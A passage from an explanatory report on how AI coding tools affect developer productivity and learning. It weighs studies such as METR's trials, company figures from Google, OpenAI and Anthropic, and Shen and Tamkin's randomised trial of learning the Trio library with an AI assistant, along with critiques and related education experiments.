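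Some of these figures describe time and others describe output, which makes them easy to misread. A 50% rise in output per hour is the same as a 33% cut in the time per task. The table converts each result, assuming that working hours didn't change.

| Estimate | Time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 19% more | 16% fewer |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 22% more |
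| METR, late 2025, new developers | 4% less | 4% more |
| Cui and colleagues, GitHub Copilot | 21% less | 26% more |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates, August 2025 | 33% less | 50% more |

Counting output can overstate productivity gains, because developers can split one change into three or accept a long program from an AI where a short one would do. Timing tasks avoids this problem. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Counting lines would have shown a large productivity gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, since developers sometimes used AI to do more than the task required.

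The same caution applies to the biggest numbers from AI companies. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. Agents produce a lot of code that people used to write or leave unwritten, but that doesn't mean each engineer is eight times as productive. Michels and colleagues also cite records from software teams in which time spent on code review rose by 441%. An increase that large can use up much of the time AI saves on writing code.

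Michels and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between studies comes from the kind of code involved. They conjecture that AI brings real gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse on old, complicated programs. This fits METR's first trial, but no study in their review was designed to test it. The conjecture fits less well with some recent company results. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, Google's engineers and agents completed a complex code migration (moving existing code to a new system) six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. However, a migration has a clear end point, which makes it easier to test than most work on old code.

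### Faster coding, but not always faster projects

Google's own figures show that AI can write much more of a company's code without significantly speeding up its research and development. AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, three times its share in October 2024. Yet in October 2026, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of Google's most capable models, stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development.

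Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the AI or contribute to the work. Both can be true because an agent can write every line of a change after an engineer has told it to try a different approach. The company's internal index of model capability had also kept rising at its usual rate. One model, Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

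A formula known as Amdahl's law helps to explain how AI can do so much of the coding without speeding up the whole project by nearly as much. If writing code takes a fraction $p$ of a project's time, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, then the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 30 days of writing code, and AI makes the coding five times faster. Coding then takes six days and the whole project takes 76, which makes it about 1.3 times faster. If the extra code adds ten days of review, the project takes 86 days. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 70 days.

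In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This is hard to reconcile fully with the October report, though the lab's tools may have improved in the meantime, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is better evidence of the size of the effect because it draws on measurements of the lab's progress, while his statement is an executive's judgement.

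In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. It expected overall progress to grow more slowly than code output or the number of experiments because research has many other bottlenecks, but it still thought that agents were meaningfully speeding up its research.

OpenAI's November figures show that agents' success varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At that price, a company has to consider whether the work is worth the cost as well as how much time it saves.

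AI probably speeds up most software engineers by now, since even METR's biased sample from late 2025 suggested a speedup and the tools have improved a great deal since. It is much less certain how much sooner projects get finished, and counting code is a poor way to measure that.

### How much of the work is new?

Some of the gain consists of work that nobody would have done without AI. Multiplying two of the estimates from Anthropic's 2025 survey, the 59% of work that involved Claude and the 27% of that work that was new, gives a rough figure for the new share of all work:

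$$0.59 \times 0.27 \approx 0.16$$

Suppose an engineer would produce 100 units of work without AI and produces 150 with it, in line with the reported 50% gain. About 16% of the 150 units, or 24 units, would be new, which is nearly half of the 50 extra units. The engineer would eventually have done the other 26 anyway, but AI let them do that work sooner.

This calculation assumes that the percentages are shares of output, that people reported them accurately, and that the same share of assisted work is new for heavy and light users of Claude. If the 59% is instead a share of respondents' time, the 41% of their time without Claude would produce 41 units at the old rate. The time with Claude would produce the other 109, and 27% of that is about 29 units.

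The estimate is more sensitive to the size of the overall gain. If output had risen by only 20%, about 19 of the 20 extra units would be new work. If it had risen by 10%, about 17.5 units would be new work, but total output would have grown by only 10 units. Engineers would be doing less of their original work than they would have done without AI, because dashboards and side projects had taken its place. The 27% therefore can't be added on top of the productivity gain.

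### What the new work is worth

Work that people skipped before AI because it took too long was probably worth less, on average, than the work they chose to do. Suppose a dashboard takes ten hours to build by hand and one hour with AI. Nobody was going to build it by hand, which suggests that it was worth less than ten hours of an engineer's time. If it was worth four, the benefit of building it with AI is three hours, not the nine that the engineer may feel they saved. If the value of such projects is spread evenly between one and ten hours, the average benefit is four and a half hours, half of the apparent saving.

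This may be another reason reported gains are larger than measured ones. METR's experiments measured how long people took to do work they had already planned. When people are asked how much AI helps them, they may be thinking of how long it would take to produce all their current output by hand, including the parts they would never have attempted without AI.

However, people also leave valuable work undone, sometimes because they dislike it. Anthropic's respondents said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. Sometimes the benefit comes too late or goes to somebody else. An engineer with a deadline on Friday may skip a test that would have saved a colleague two days of debugging the following year. Engineers may also skip documentation, which mostly helps people who arrive after its author has moved on. AI may therefore get people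 to do work that was already worth doing.

Exploratory experiments can also be worth more than they seem, because only the best result has to be useful. One Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. If each approach independently had a 10% chance of working, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance that at least one worked. In practice, the chance would be lower, because copies of the same model are likely to share some blind spots. Trying many approaches also makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, so someone has to be able to tell whether a promising result is real.

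### The new work needs checking too

Some new work needs very little checking. An engineer can delete the code from a failed experiment without reading most of it. But a dashboard that adds up the wrong numbers may mislead people for months, and a badly designed test can give engineers false confidence in the program it checks. Small tools also need repairs when the programs they work with change.

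Checking the new work can take noticeable time even when each piece is small. If 100 units represent a 40-hour week, the 24 units of new work in the example above would have taken about ten hours to do by hand. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, it adds about two hours a week for each engineer. The extra checking may be worthwhile for useful tests but not for a dashboard that nobody opens.

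Who checks the work also matters, because Anthropic links much of the new work to engineers using Claude outside their main expertise. One engineer who normally worked on the back end, the part of a program that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude and surprised the company's designers. The engineer said it was far better than anything they could have made alone. The designers could judge how the interface looked and behaved, but checking its code would take someone who knew how to write that kind of code.

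## Do engineers learn less when AI helps with an unfamiliar task?

An engineer who uses AI to build something outside their own field might learn the new field along the way, or might end up with a working program they barely understand. Shen and Tamkin tested which is more likely in a randomised trial published in January 2026. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme.

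### Learning a library in 35 minutes

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-working platform and paid each a flat $150. All had more than a year's experience of Python, wrote it at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio, the Python library for asynchronous programs. Most were not beginners at programming. Twenty-nine had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, though some of those years may have been at university or on hobby projects. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) nevertheless describes the participants as mostly junior.

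Everyone began with a short warm-up in ordinary Python, without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio. The first was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run, and the second was a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The instructions included starter code and brief explanations of ideas such as the "nursery", a block of code that starts several jobs at once and waits for them all to finish.

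Everyone could search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct answer to either task if asked. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also told them to work as fast as they could.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants couldn't use AI to answer them. It covered seven ideas from the tasks and tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding, three of the four coding skills described earlier. One question asked what happens to a parent task in Trio when a child task fails with an unhandled error. Another showed code that opened a nursery incorrectly. Shen and Tamkin registered their marking scheme before the experiment, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the answers.

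### Lower scores and little time saved

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, an effect size of d = 0.738. If AI made no difference to scores, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person from the group with AI about 70% of the time.

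With only 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to seven points, so the loss with AI could be anywhere from a single easy question to a quarter of the marks. Random assignment also didn't balance the groups perfectly. Six people in the group without AI had full marks on an earlier five-question test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the group with AI. But the group with AI had been faster in the warm-up, taking 6.5 minutes rather than eight. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result (d = 0.725).

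The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin point out that both groups read a similar amount of code during the tasks, while the group without AI did more debugging. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a few questions of each type can't measure a skill precisely.

People with AI finished about two minutes faster (roughly 23 minutes versus 25), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The comparison probably understates the time AI saved, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. But a few people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant, and some spent as long as six minutes on a single question.

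Participants who used AI seem to have noticed that they were learning less. The group without AI rated their own learning higher, and one person with AI wrote "I feel like I got lazy" and said they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. These impressions matched the quiz results, at least on average, whereas the developers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their speed.

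### Was the gap 15% or 17%?

Shen and Tamkin say that AI reduced scores by 17%, but a drop of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. The 17% figure remains in the latest version of the paper, from 1 February 2026.

The "17% lower" figure probably comes from the group averages in the text of Anthropic's page, which are 50% with AI and 67% without. The chart on the same page shows the group without AI at about 65%, which fits the 4.15-point gap better, so the true difference was probably about 15 percentage points. "17% lower" would also be wrong as a relative difference, because 50% is 23% lower than 65%. The discrepancy between 15 and 17 points is small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 52 people.

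### Six ways of using the assistant

People with AI used it very differently. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups, according to what they asked, how often they asked, and how much time they spent coding:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative debugging: repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
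| Progressive reliance: asked a question or two, then let it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Delegation: had it write all the code from the start | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry: asked only about ideas and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Code with explanation: asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Code, then questions: got the code first, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

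These groups contain 24 of the 26 people with AI. Weighting each group's score by its size gives almost exactly the average that Anthropic reports:

$$\frac{4(24) + 4(35) + 4(39) + 7(65) + 3(68) + 2(86)}{24} \approx 51\%$$

But few people scored near the average of 51%. The 12 people in the three low-scoring groups averaged 33%, while the 12 in the other three averaged 69%, slightly more than people who worked without AI. The high scorers took about as long as the low scorers, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 24. Delegating to the AI was the fastest method. Repeatedly asking it to debug was the slowest, and the people who did this had the lowest scores.

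The trial can't show whether people can avoid the harm by asking for explanations, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that more capable or more motivated learners may be the ones who ask for explanations. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming can ask one precise question about Trio and work out the rest, while someone who is lost is more likely to paste an error into the chat and might have scored badly however they used the assistant.

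Experience with AI could matter too. Graham Lee's *Opinionated Read*, a critical commentary on the trial, notes that the researchers recruited people who had tried AI assistants but didn't test whether more experienced users chose better methods. Random assignment should roughly balance that experience between the two halves of the trial, but it doesn't balance it between the six groups.

The groups are also tiny. Individual scores typically varied by about 20 percentage points around the average, so luck could easily move the average of a two-person group by 15 points. If Shen and Tamkin had formed six groups of these sizes at random, the three highest-scoring groups would probably still have beaten the three lowest-scoring ones by around 15 points. The actual gap of 36 or 37 points suggests that more than luck separated the high and low scorers, but the cause may have been the people rather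 than their methods.

The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest. Only four people with AI wrote most of their code without copying or pasting from the assistant, so at least three of the seven in the conceptual inquiry group must have taken some code from the assistant's answers. An experimenter would have to assign the methods at random as well to find out which ones help.

### Did people learn by fixing errors?

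Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI.

Many of the errors were misspelt names, which teach a programmer very little. But people without AI also met more errors that came from misunderstanding asynchronous code. One was the forgotten `await` from the online shop example. Another comes from giving Trio a job in the wrong form:

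```python
nursery.start_soon(refund_customer(order))   # wrong
nursery.start_soon(refund_customer, order)   # right
```

The first line calls the function immediately and passes the resulting coroutine to Trio. Trio needs the function and its input separately so it can call the function itself. A programmer who fixes this mistake has to work out the difference between a function and the coroutine it creates, which was one of the ideas in the quiz.

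The quiz also tested how to debug a coroutine that the program never awaits, which some people without AI had just practised. They had learned something useful, but their higher debugging scores may partly reflect familiarity with a few Trio errors, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well they would debug an unrelated program.

Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people learn from errors they fix themselves. A blog post, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects that the people who used AI for iterative debugging met the most errors and took the longest, yet scored lowest. But those people used AI to deal with their errors. The conceptual inquiry group also met many errors, fixed them without AI, and averaged 65%. This contrast supports Shen and Tamkin's explanation, though it compares only four people with seven.

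The explanation fits the two highest scorers less well, because they let AI write the code and then questioned it. If their scores weren't just luck, people can also learn by thinking hard about code that already works.

Shen and Tamkin found that people who used a larger share of their questions for debugging tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41). This could be because handing over the debugging stops people learning, or because people who understand less need more help with it. The correlation is also based on only nine debugging questions in the whole trial. A better test would be to plant the same errors in everyone's code, then randomly assign half the people to have AI fix them and the other half to fix them themselves.

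### What happened in the pilots

Before the main trial, Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots, partly to prevent cheating. In the first, with 39 participants, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with 107 participants, the researchers gave stricter warnings, but about 25% still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. In the third pilot, the recordings showed people scrolling between quiz questions for clues to the answers, so the researchers put the questions on separate pages.

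The fourth pilot had 20 participants and the same two tasks as the main trial. Here AI did save time, and the effect was large (d = 1.11, p = 0.03). In the AI group, 90% finished both tasks, compared with 60% in the group without AI. The recordings showed that people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as formatting text or catching errors. The researchers wanted to study how people learn Trio, so they added hints about this syntax to the main trial.

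Those hints probably removed some of the work on which AI saves the most time. Engineers often forget syntax at work, and an assistant can supply it in seconds. The main trial shows that AI saved little time on these two tasks once participants had help with the routine parts. It doesn't rule out that AI can save time in other cases where engineers are learning something new.

The fourth pilot also found a much larger gap in quiz scores (d = 1.7). Small pilots often exaggerate effects, so Shen and Tamkin planned the main trial around an effect half that size. The effect it found was slightly smaller than that, in the same direction as the pilot's.

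### How well the result survives its critics

The software engineer Goedecke argues in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the trial underestimates how much time AI saves because half of the AI group retyped the assistant's code by hand. Nine people typed out the code and four mixed typing with pasting. Goedecke calculates that those with AI were 25% faster if the people who spent most of their time retyping are left out.

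This is a fair criticism of the timing result, since an engineer at work would normally paste the code or use an agent that edits the files directly. But the 25% isn't a reliable estimate either, because removing people from only one side of an experiment makes the two sides no longer comparable. The people who pasted may have been faster workers anyway. The learning result is less affected, because those who retyped the code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that typing out code doesn't make people think about it.

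*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* objects more broadly to the comparison. People without AI had to work in an unfamiliar online editor, apparently without the code completion that programmers normally have, and under more time pressure. The post argues that the trial compared people who had proper tools with people who didn't, and so can't support any conclusion about learning. The handicap was real, and it is another reason to distrust the timing result. But stress and poor tools should have made learning harder, and the group without AI still scored higher. The handicap could explain their higher scores only if struggling with the editor taught them about Trio, which seems unlikely.

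Lee considers the results for the least experienced programmers good news, because AI appeared to make them much faster without significantly lowering their scores. However, only four people in the trial had three years of experience or less, two in each group. With so few people, no realistic difference in scores would be statistically significant. On average, people at every level of experience scored higher without AI, but the trial provides almost no evidence about whether AI lowers beginners' scores.

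#### No reason to learn

Participants had little reason to learn Trio. They earned the same $150 whatever they scored, and would probably never use the library again. One participant who had AI wrote that they had wanted to understand Trio far better than the time limit allowed. At work, an engineer who adopts a library may have to maintain the code for years, so they have more reason to understand it.

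Both groups had the same incentives, so these can't explain the gap by themselves, but they could have made it larger. People without AI had to learn some Trio to finish the tasks, even if they didn't care about it, while people with AI could finish without learning any. The trial mainly shows what happens when AI makes learning optional and the instructions favor speed. Some engineers work under similar conditions, particularly when they have a deadline, but the trial is less realistic for someone whose manager gives them a week to study a new system.

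#### An immediate quiz

Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. Both critical commentaries argue that it measured short-term recall rather than skill, and Anthropic acknowledges that the trial can't show whether immediate scores predict long-term development. The objection is only partly right, because several questions required people to find a fault in code they hadn't seen before, which takes more than recall. But people forget much of what they learn in a single hour. The gap between the groups could shrink if both forgot nearly everything, or grow if people remember best what they worked out for themselves. Researchers need delayed tests to find out, and some later trials have used them.

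The trial measured how well participants formed new skills, not whether they lost existing ones, although Shen and Tamkin write of an "erosion" of skills. Even if the gap lasted, an experienced programmer who missed how nurseries work could probably catch up in an afternoon. The harm would be serious if this happened with every new library for years, or to beginners learning to debug for the first time.

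#### An old model

GPT-4o is far behind today's models, and Goedecke wonders whether people would have had fewer problems with a better one. They might have, but GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely, so its weakness at coding can't explain much of the gap. A better model would give fewer wrong answers and leave people with even fewer errors to fix, but it might also explain Trio more clearly to anyone who asked. The effect of newer models on learning therefore probably depends on how many people ask for explanations, which could change as people get used to the tools.

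#### No colleague to ask

Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests that people learn less with an AI assistant than when they work alone with a search engine and clear instructions. As they acknowledge, they didn't compare AI with help from a person, which is the comparison that matters most for mentorship. A junior engineer who gets stuck at work can usually ask someone. A good mentor might ask what the junior has tried and give a hint, but a colleague who takes over the keyboard may teach as little as an assistant that writes the answer. The trial therefore can't show whether juniors lose anything when they take a question to AI instead of a senior engineer.

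#### Learning less from more tasks

Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that they may learn more overall if they do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn the same amount overall by doing a third more of them.

In the trial, the extra speed didn't make up for the lower scores. People with AI scored about 77% as high as those without it and worked about 9% faster, so in the same time they would have earned roughly 84% as many points. Those who delegated everything to AI scored only 60% as high but worked 28% faster, so they would have earned about 77% as many points in the same time. These calculations overstate how much the AI group learned relative to the others, because some of everyone's points came from lucky guesses and from what they already knew about asynchronous programming. They also assume that each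 new task teaches something different.

Today's agents could probably finish both tasks in a few minutes. If people still learned as much from each task, the extra tasks they could do would easily make up the difference. But someone who hands over a task and glances at the result may learn almost nothing from it, and doing ten times as many tasks that way would not help much. Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working slowly through a program by hand, and suggests engineers may need to spend perhaps a fifth of their time studying their programs. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed people up at what they already know how to do but make it harder to learn new things.

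### Would agents make it worse?

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do. A person using a chat assistant has to decide what to ask, read the answer and put the code in the right place, while an agent can do nearly all of this. They therefore argue that their result should be a lower bound on how much thinking people hand over to AI. Anthropic also expects a larger effect with products such as Claude Code.

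This is plausible, and the low scores of the people who delegated everything support it. But the trial didn't include an agent, and some of its results complicate the argument. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people may learn from the effort of composing a question, yet those who asked more questions did not score clearly higher or lower. Copying code by hand, which an agent would also make unnecessary, made no noticeable difference to scores. If most of the lost learning comes from not thinking about the code, people who already delegate to a chat assistant may lose little more by switching to an agent. The larger risk would be to people who now ask questions and write their own code, if they stopped doing so once they had an agent.

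Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) did test an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but the loss they found was in people's understanding of the program they had just made. To check Shen and Tamkin's prediction, a trial of agents would need to test whether people had learned a library they could use in other work.

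## Do other experiments agree, and does it matter how the AI is used?

Shen and Tamkin's immediate quiz couldn't show how long the gap between their groups would last. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested students twice, 48 hours apart. Their trial at the University of New South Wales involved 59 computer science students, mostly beginners, who had 30 minutes to solve three problems in C, the language of their introductory course. Each problem was a short program with one function left to write. Just over half the students could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5. The others could search Google with its AI features turned off. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, apart from balancing the groups by gender.

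Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for students without it, and took about 16 minutes rather than 24. But they did worse on a quiz about the work, which both groups took without AI and without seeing their code. Immediately after the session, they scored 41% and the students without AI scored 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. These results leave out four students, including one who had ChatGPT but never used it. The effect sizes for the two quiz gaps are 0.71 and 0.77, close to the 0.74 in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

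Each group lost only one or two points in two days, and the small difference in how much they forgot could easily be due to chance (p = .391). The students with ChatGPT therefore seem to have learned less in the first place, rather than forgotten the material faster. If so, a refresher course would have to teach them the material rather than remind them of it. But this is a weak test of forgetting, because students answered the same ten questions both times. Trying to recall something strengthens the memory of it, so the first quiz may have helped both groups remember.

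The quiz also mixed general programming concepts with details of the student's own solutions. When asked to recall a line of code they had submitted, 85% of students without AI did so accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Someone who pastes in a function has little reason to remember its wording, and forgetting it means they don't know that particular program, not that they lack a skill. The 12-point gap may therefore overstate how much less C the ChatGPT group learned.

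### Experiments that found no loss

Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran one of the first trials of this kind in 2023, with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 who learned Python over ten sessions. Some had Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned descriptions into code. Contractor and Reyes (2026) summarise the results in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Learners with Codex did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations. On an immediate test without AI, they scored almost the same as the others (61.3% versus 62.9%). A week later they did somewhat better at modifying code, but the difference was marginal. The trial is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows that people can get a lot of help from AI without learning measurably less.

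Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found something similar in two laboratory experiments in Germany, with 107 and 69 university students. Most had never used Python. They took a test, spent 45 minutes on a series of 24 short lessons with exercises, and then took a second test without AI. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-3.5 during the lessons. In the first experiment, students with AI improved by 5.4 questions out of 20 and those without it by 4.8. In the second, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the first experiment's results make it unlikely that AI reduced students' improvement by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is less than a third of the loss Shen and Tamkin found.

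Unlike Shen and Tamkin's participants, the German students were paid to learn, earning a euro for each correct answer on the second test.

In the first of the two German experiments, the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers hadn't intended. They ran the second three weeks later with copying and pasting allowed. The share of messages in which students asked the AI for a solution rose from 42% to 64%, and the share in which they asked for an explanation fell from 31% to 18%. The researchers didn't assign students to the two experiments at random, but the minor inconvenience of being unable to paste seems to have made students use the AI less as a source of answers, and coding agents remove even the work of pasting.

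Contractor and Reyes's own trial found that AI improved learning. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. On tests taken without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. However, the tests covered facts and concepts that a student can learn by reading a good explanation. There is less reason to expect people to learn a practical skill such as debugging that way.

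### What happens to the time that AI saves

Contractor and Reyes point out that AI can change both how long people study and how much they learn per minute. This helps explain why the trials disagree. In the New South Wales trial, the tasks were fixed and students stopped when they finished. In the German experiments and in Contractor and Reyes's own, the time was fixed, so students who finished something quickly could go on to learn something else. In the second German experiment, students with AI completed 18.0 exercises on average, compared with 14.3 for those without it.

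The New South Wales students with ChatGPT did no worse per minute of work than the others. They scored 41% on the first quiz after working for 16.4 minutes, or 2.5 percentage points per minute, while the students without AI scored 53% after 24.1 minutes, or 2.2 points per minute. Some of those points came from what students already knew, which makes the ChatGPT group's rate look better than it was. If a student who had never seen the tasks would have scored more than about 15%, the students without AI learned more per minute as well as more in total.

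Spending less time on a task can't fully explain why people learn less with AI. The two groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment spent nearly the same time on their tasks, and the people with AI still learned less. But Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026). It found that the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same as students who didn't use it.

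Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how to use their time. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve moving parts of a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, where students can't easily use AI, the time didn't change.

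On these supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 70% of word problems correctly, that would be a drop to about 64%. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. This wasn't an experiment, and the records don't show which students used AI. But they cover a much longer period than any trial here, and they suggest that many students don't spend the time they save on learning more.

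### Do people give up sooner?

AI might also reduce learning by making people less willing to struggle with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fractions, which most adults have learned and partly forgotten. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen group solved twelve problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others worked alone. The AI had been given the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

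The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could solve three without being able to do fractions. This rule and failed attention checks removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% versus 77%). The gap in skipped problems shrank to three points (10% versus 7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They report that a third experiment, on reading comprehension, followed the same pattern as the first.

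These results are good evidence that people do slightly worse just after losing access to AI, and weaker evidence that they give up sooner. A difference in practice could explain the lower scores without any loss of motivation, because the people without AI had just worked on eleven similar problems while many of the others had been getting answers from the AI. Participants also had little reason to persist, since the researchers paid everyone the same and told them there was no penalty for wrong answers, whereas an engineer with a broken program has to fix it.

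### Comparing people who chose different methods

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin found that people who asked for explanations scored higher than people who delegated.

But people who ask for hints may already be better at fractions or more determined. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI completely solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who never had AI, although the experiment was almost the same for both groups. The most likely explanation for most of that 12-point difference is that those who ignored the AI were more skilled or determined, even though the short test at the start had not detected a clear difference.

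This problem affects much of the evidence on good and bad ways of using AI. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people play the board games Connect Four and Othello with help from GPT-5.5, then play similar positions alone. Thinking aloud to the AI was correlated with better play afterwards (0.36), and asking it for the next move was correlated with worse play (−0.22). The players who thought aloud may have reasoned better to begin with.

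In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had AI write for them submitted excellent essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. Only about seven students used AI purely this way. Lehmann and colleagues found that students who asked for solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked for explanations understood more. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and again the students chose how to use AI.

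A better explanation from AI may not have much lasting effect either. In *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers*, Noviello, Sibia and colleagues (2026) randomly gave students in university programming courses at Delft and Toronto either AI-generated animations of how a program runs or written explanations of the same code. The animations improved scores on exercises immediately afterwards at Delft but not at Toronto, and made no detectable difference to final exam scores at either university.

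### Hints, guidance and notes

Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 in a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Contractor and Reyes calculate that students whose version gave hints designed by teachers scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than the unrestricted group, which removed much of the harm. But the hint version also made fewer mistakes, as Lehmann and colleagues note, so some of the benefit may have come from better information rather than from having to work out the answer.

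Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, the people whom the researchers had encouraged to do more of the thinking scored higher afterwards:

| What the researchers changed | Experiment | Effect on later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of answers | Bastani and colleagues | +0.18 standard deviations |
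| Written guidance on using AI | Gallegos | +0.22 |
| A fixed sequence of prompts | Hou and colleagues | +0.78 |
| Having to take notes | Kreijkes and colleagues | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written guidance on using AI | Franco and colleagues | No improvement |
| A tutor that guides students step by step | Bassner and colleagues | Same as ChatGPT |

Most of these effects are small. Written guidance would be the easiest approach for a company to adopt, since it costs almost nothing, but the two experiments on it had conflicting results. In the one by Franco and colleagues, students partly followed the advice, pasting fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't rise, so changing how people use AI doesn't guarantee that they will learn more.

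None of the six experiments separately tested the common advice to try a problem before asking for help. Contractor and Reyes mention a mathematics platform by Kim and colleagues (2025) on which AI would tutor students only after they had attempted each problem. A trial of the whole platform can't show how much the first attempt contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to give everyone the same AI tutor and make only some of them try first.

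### Making programmers explain or ask properly

Some of the largest effects come from small trials in programming. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an "explanation gate", which stops people from accepting AI-written code until they have explained it. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience of React, a toolkit for building web pages. Working in the Cursor editor, one group wrote code by hand, one had unrestricted help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one had the same help with the gate.

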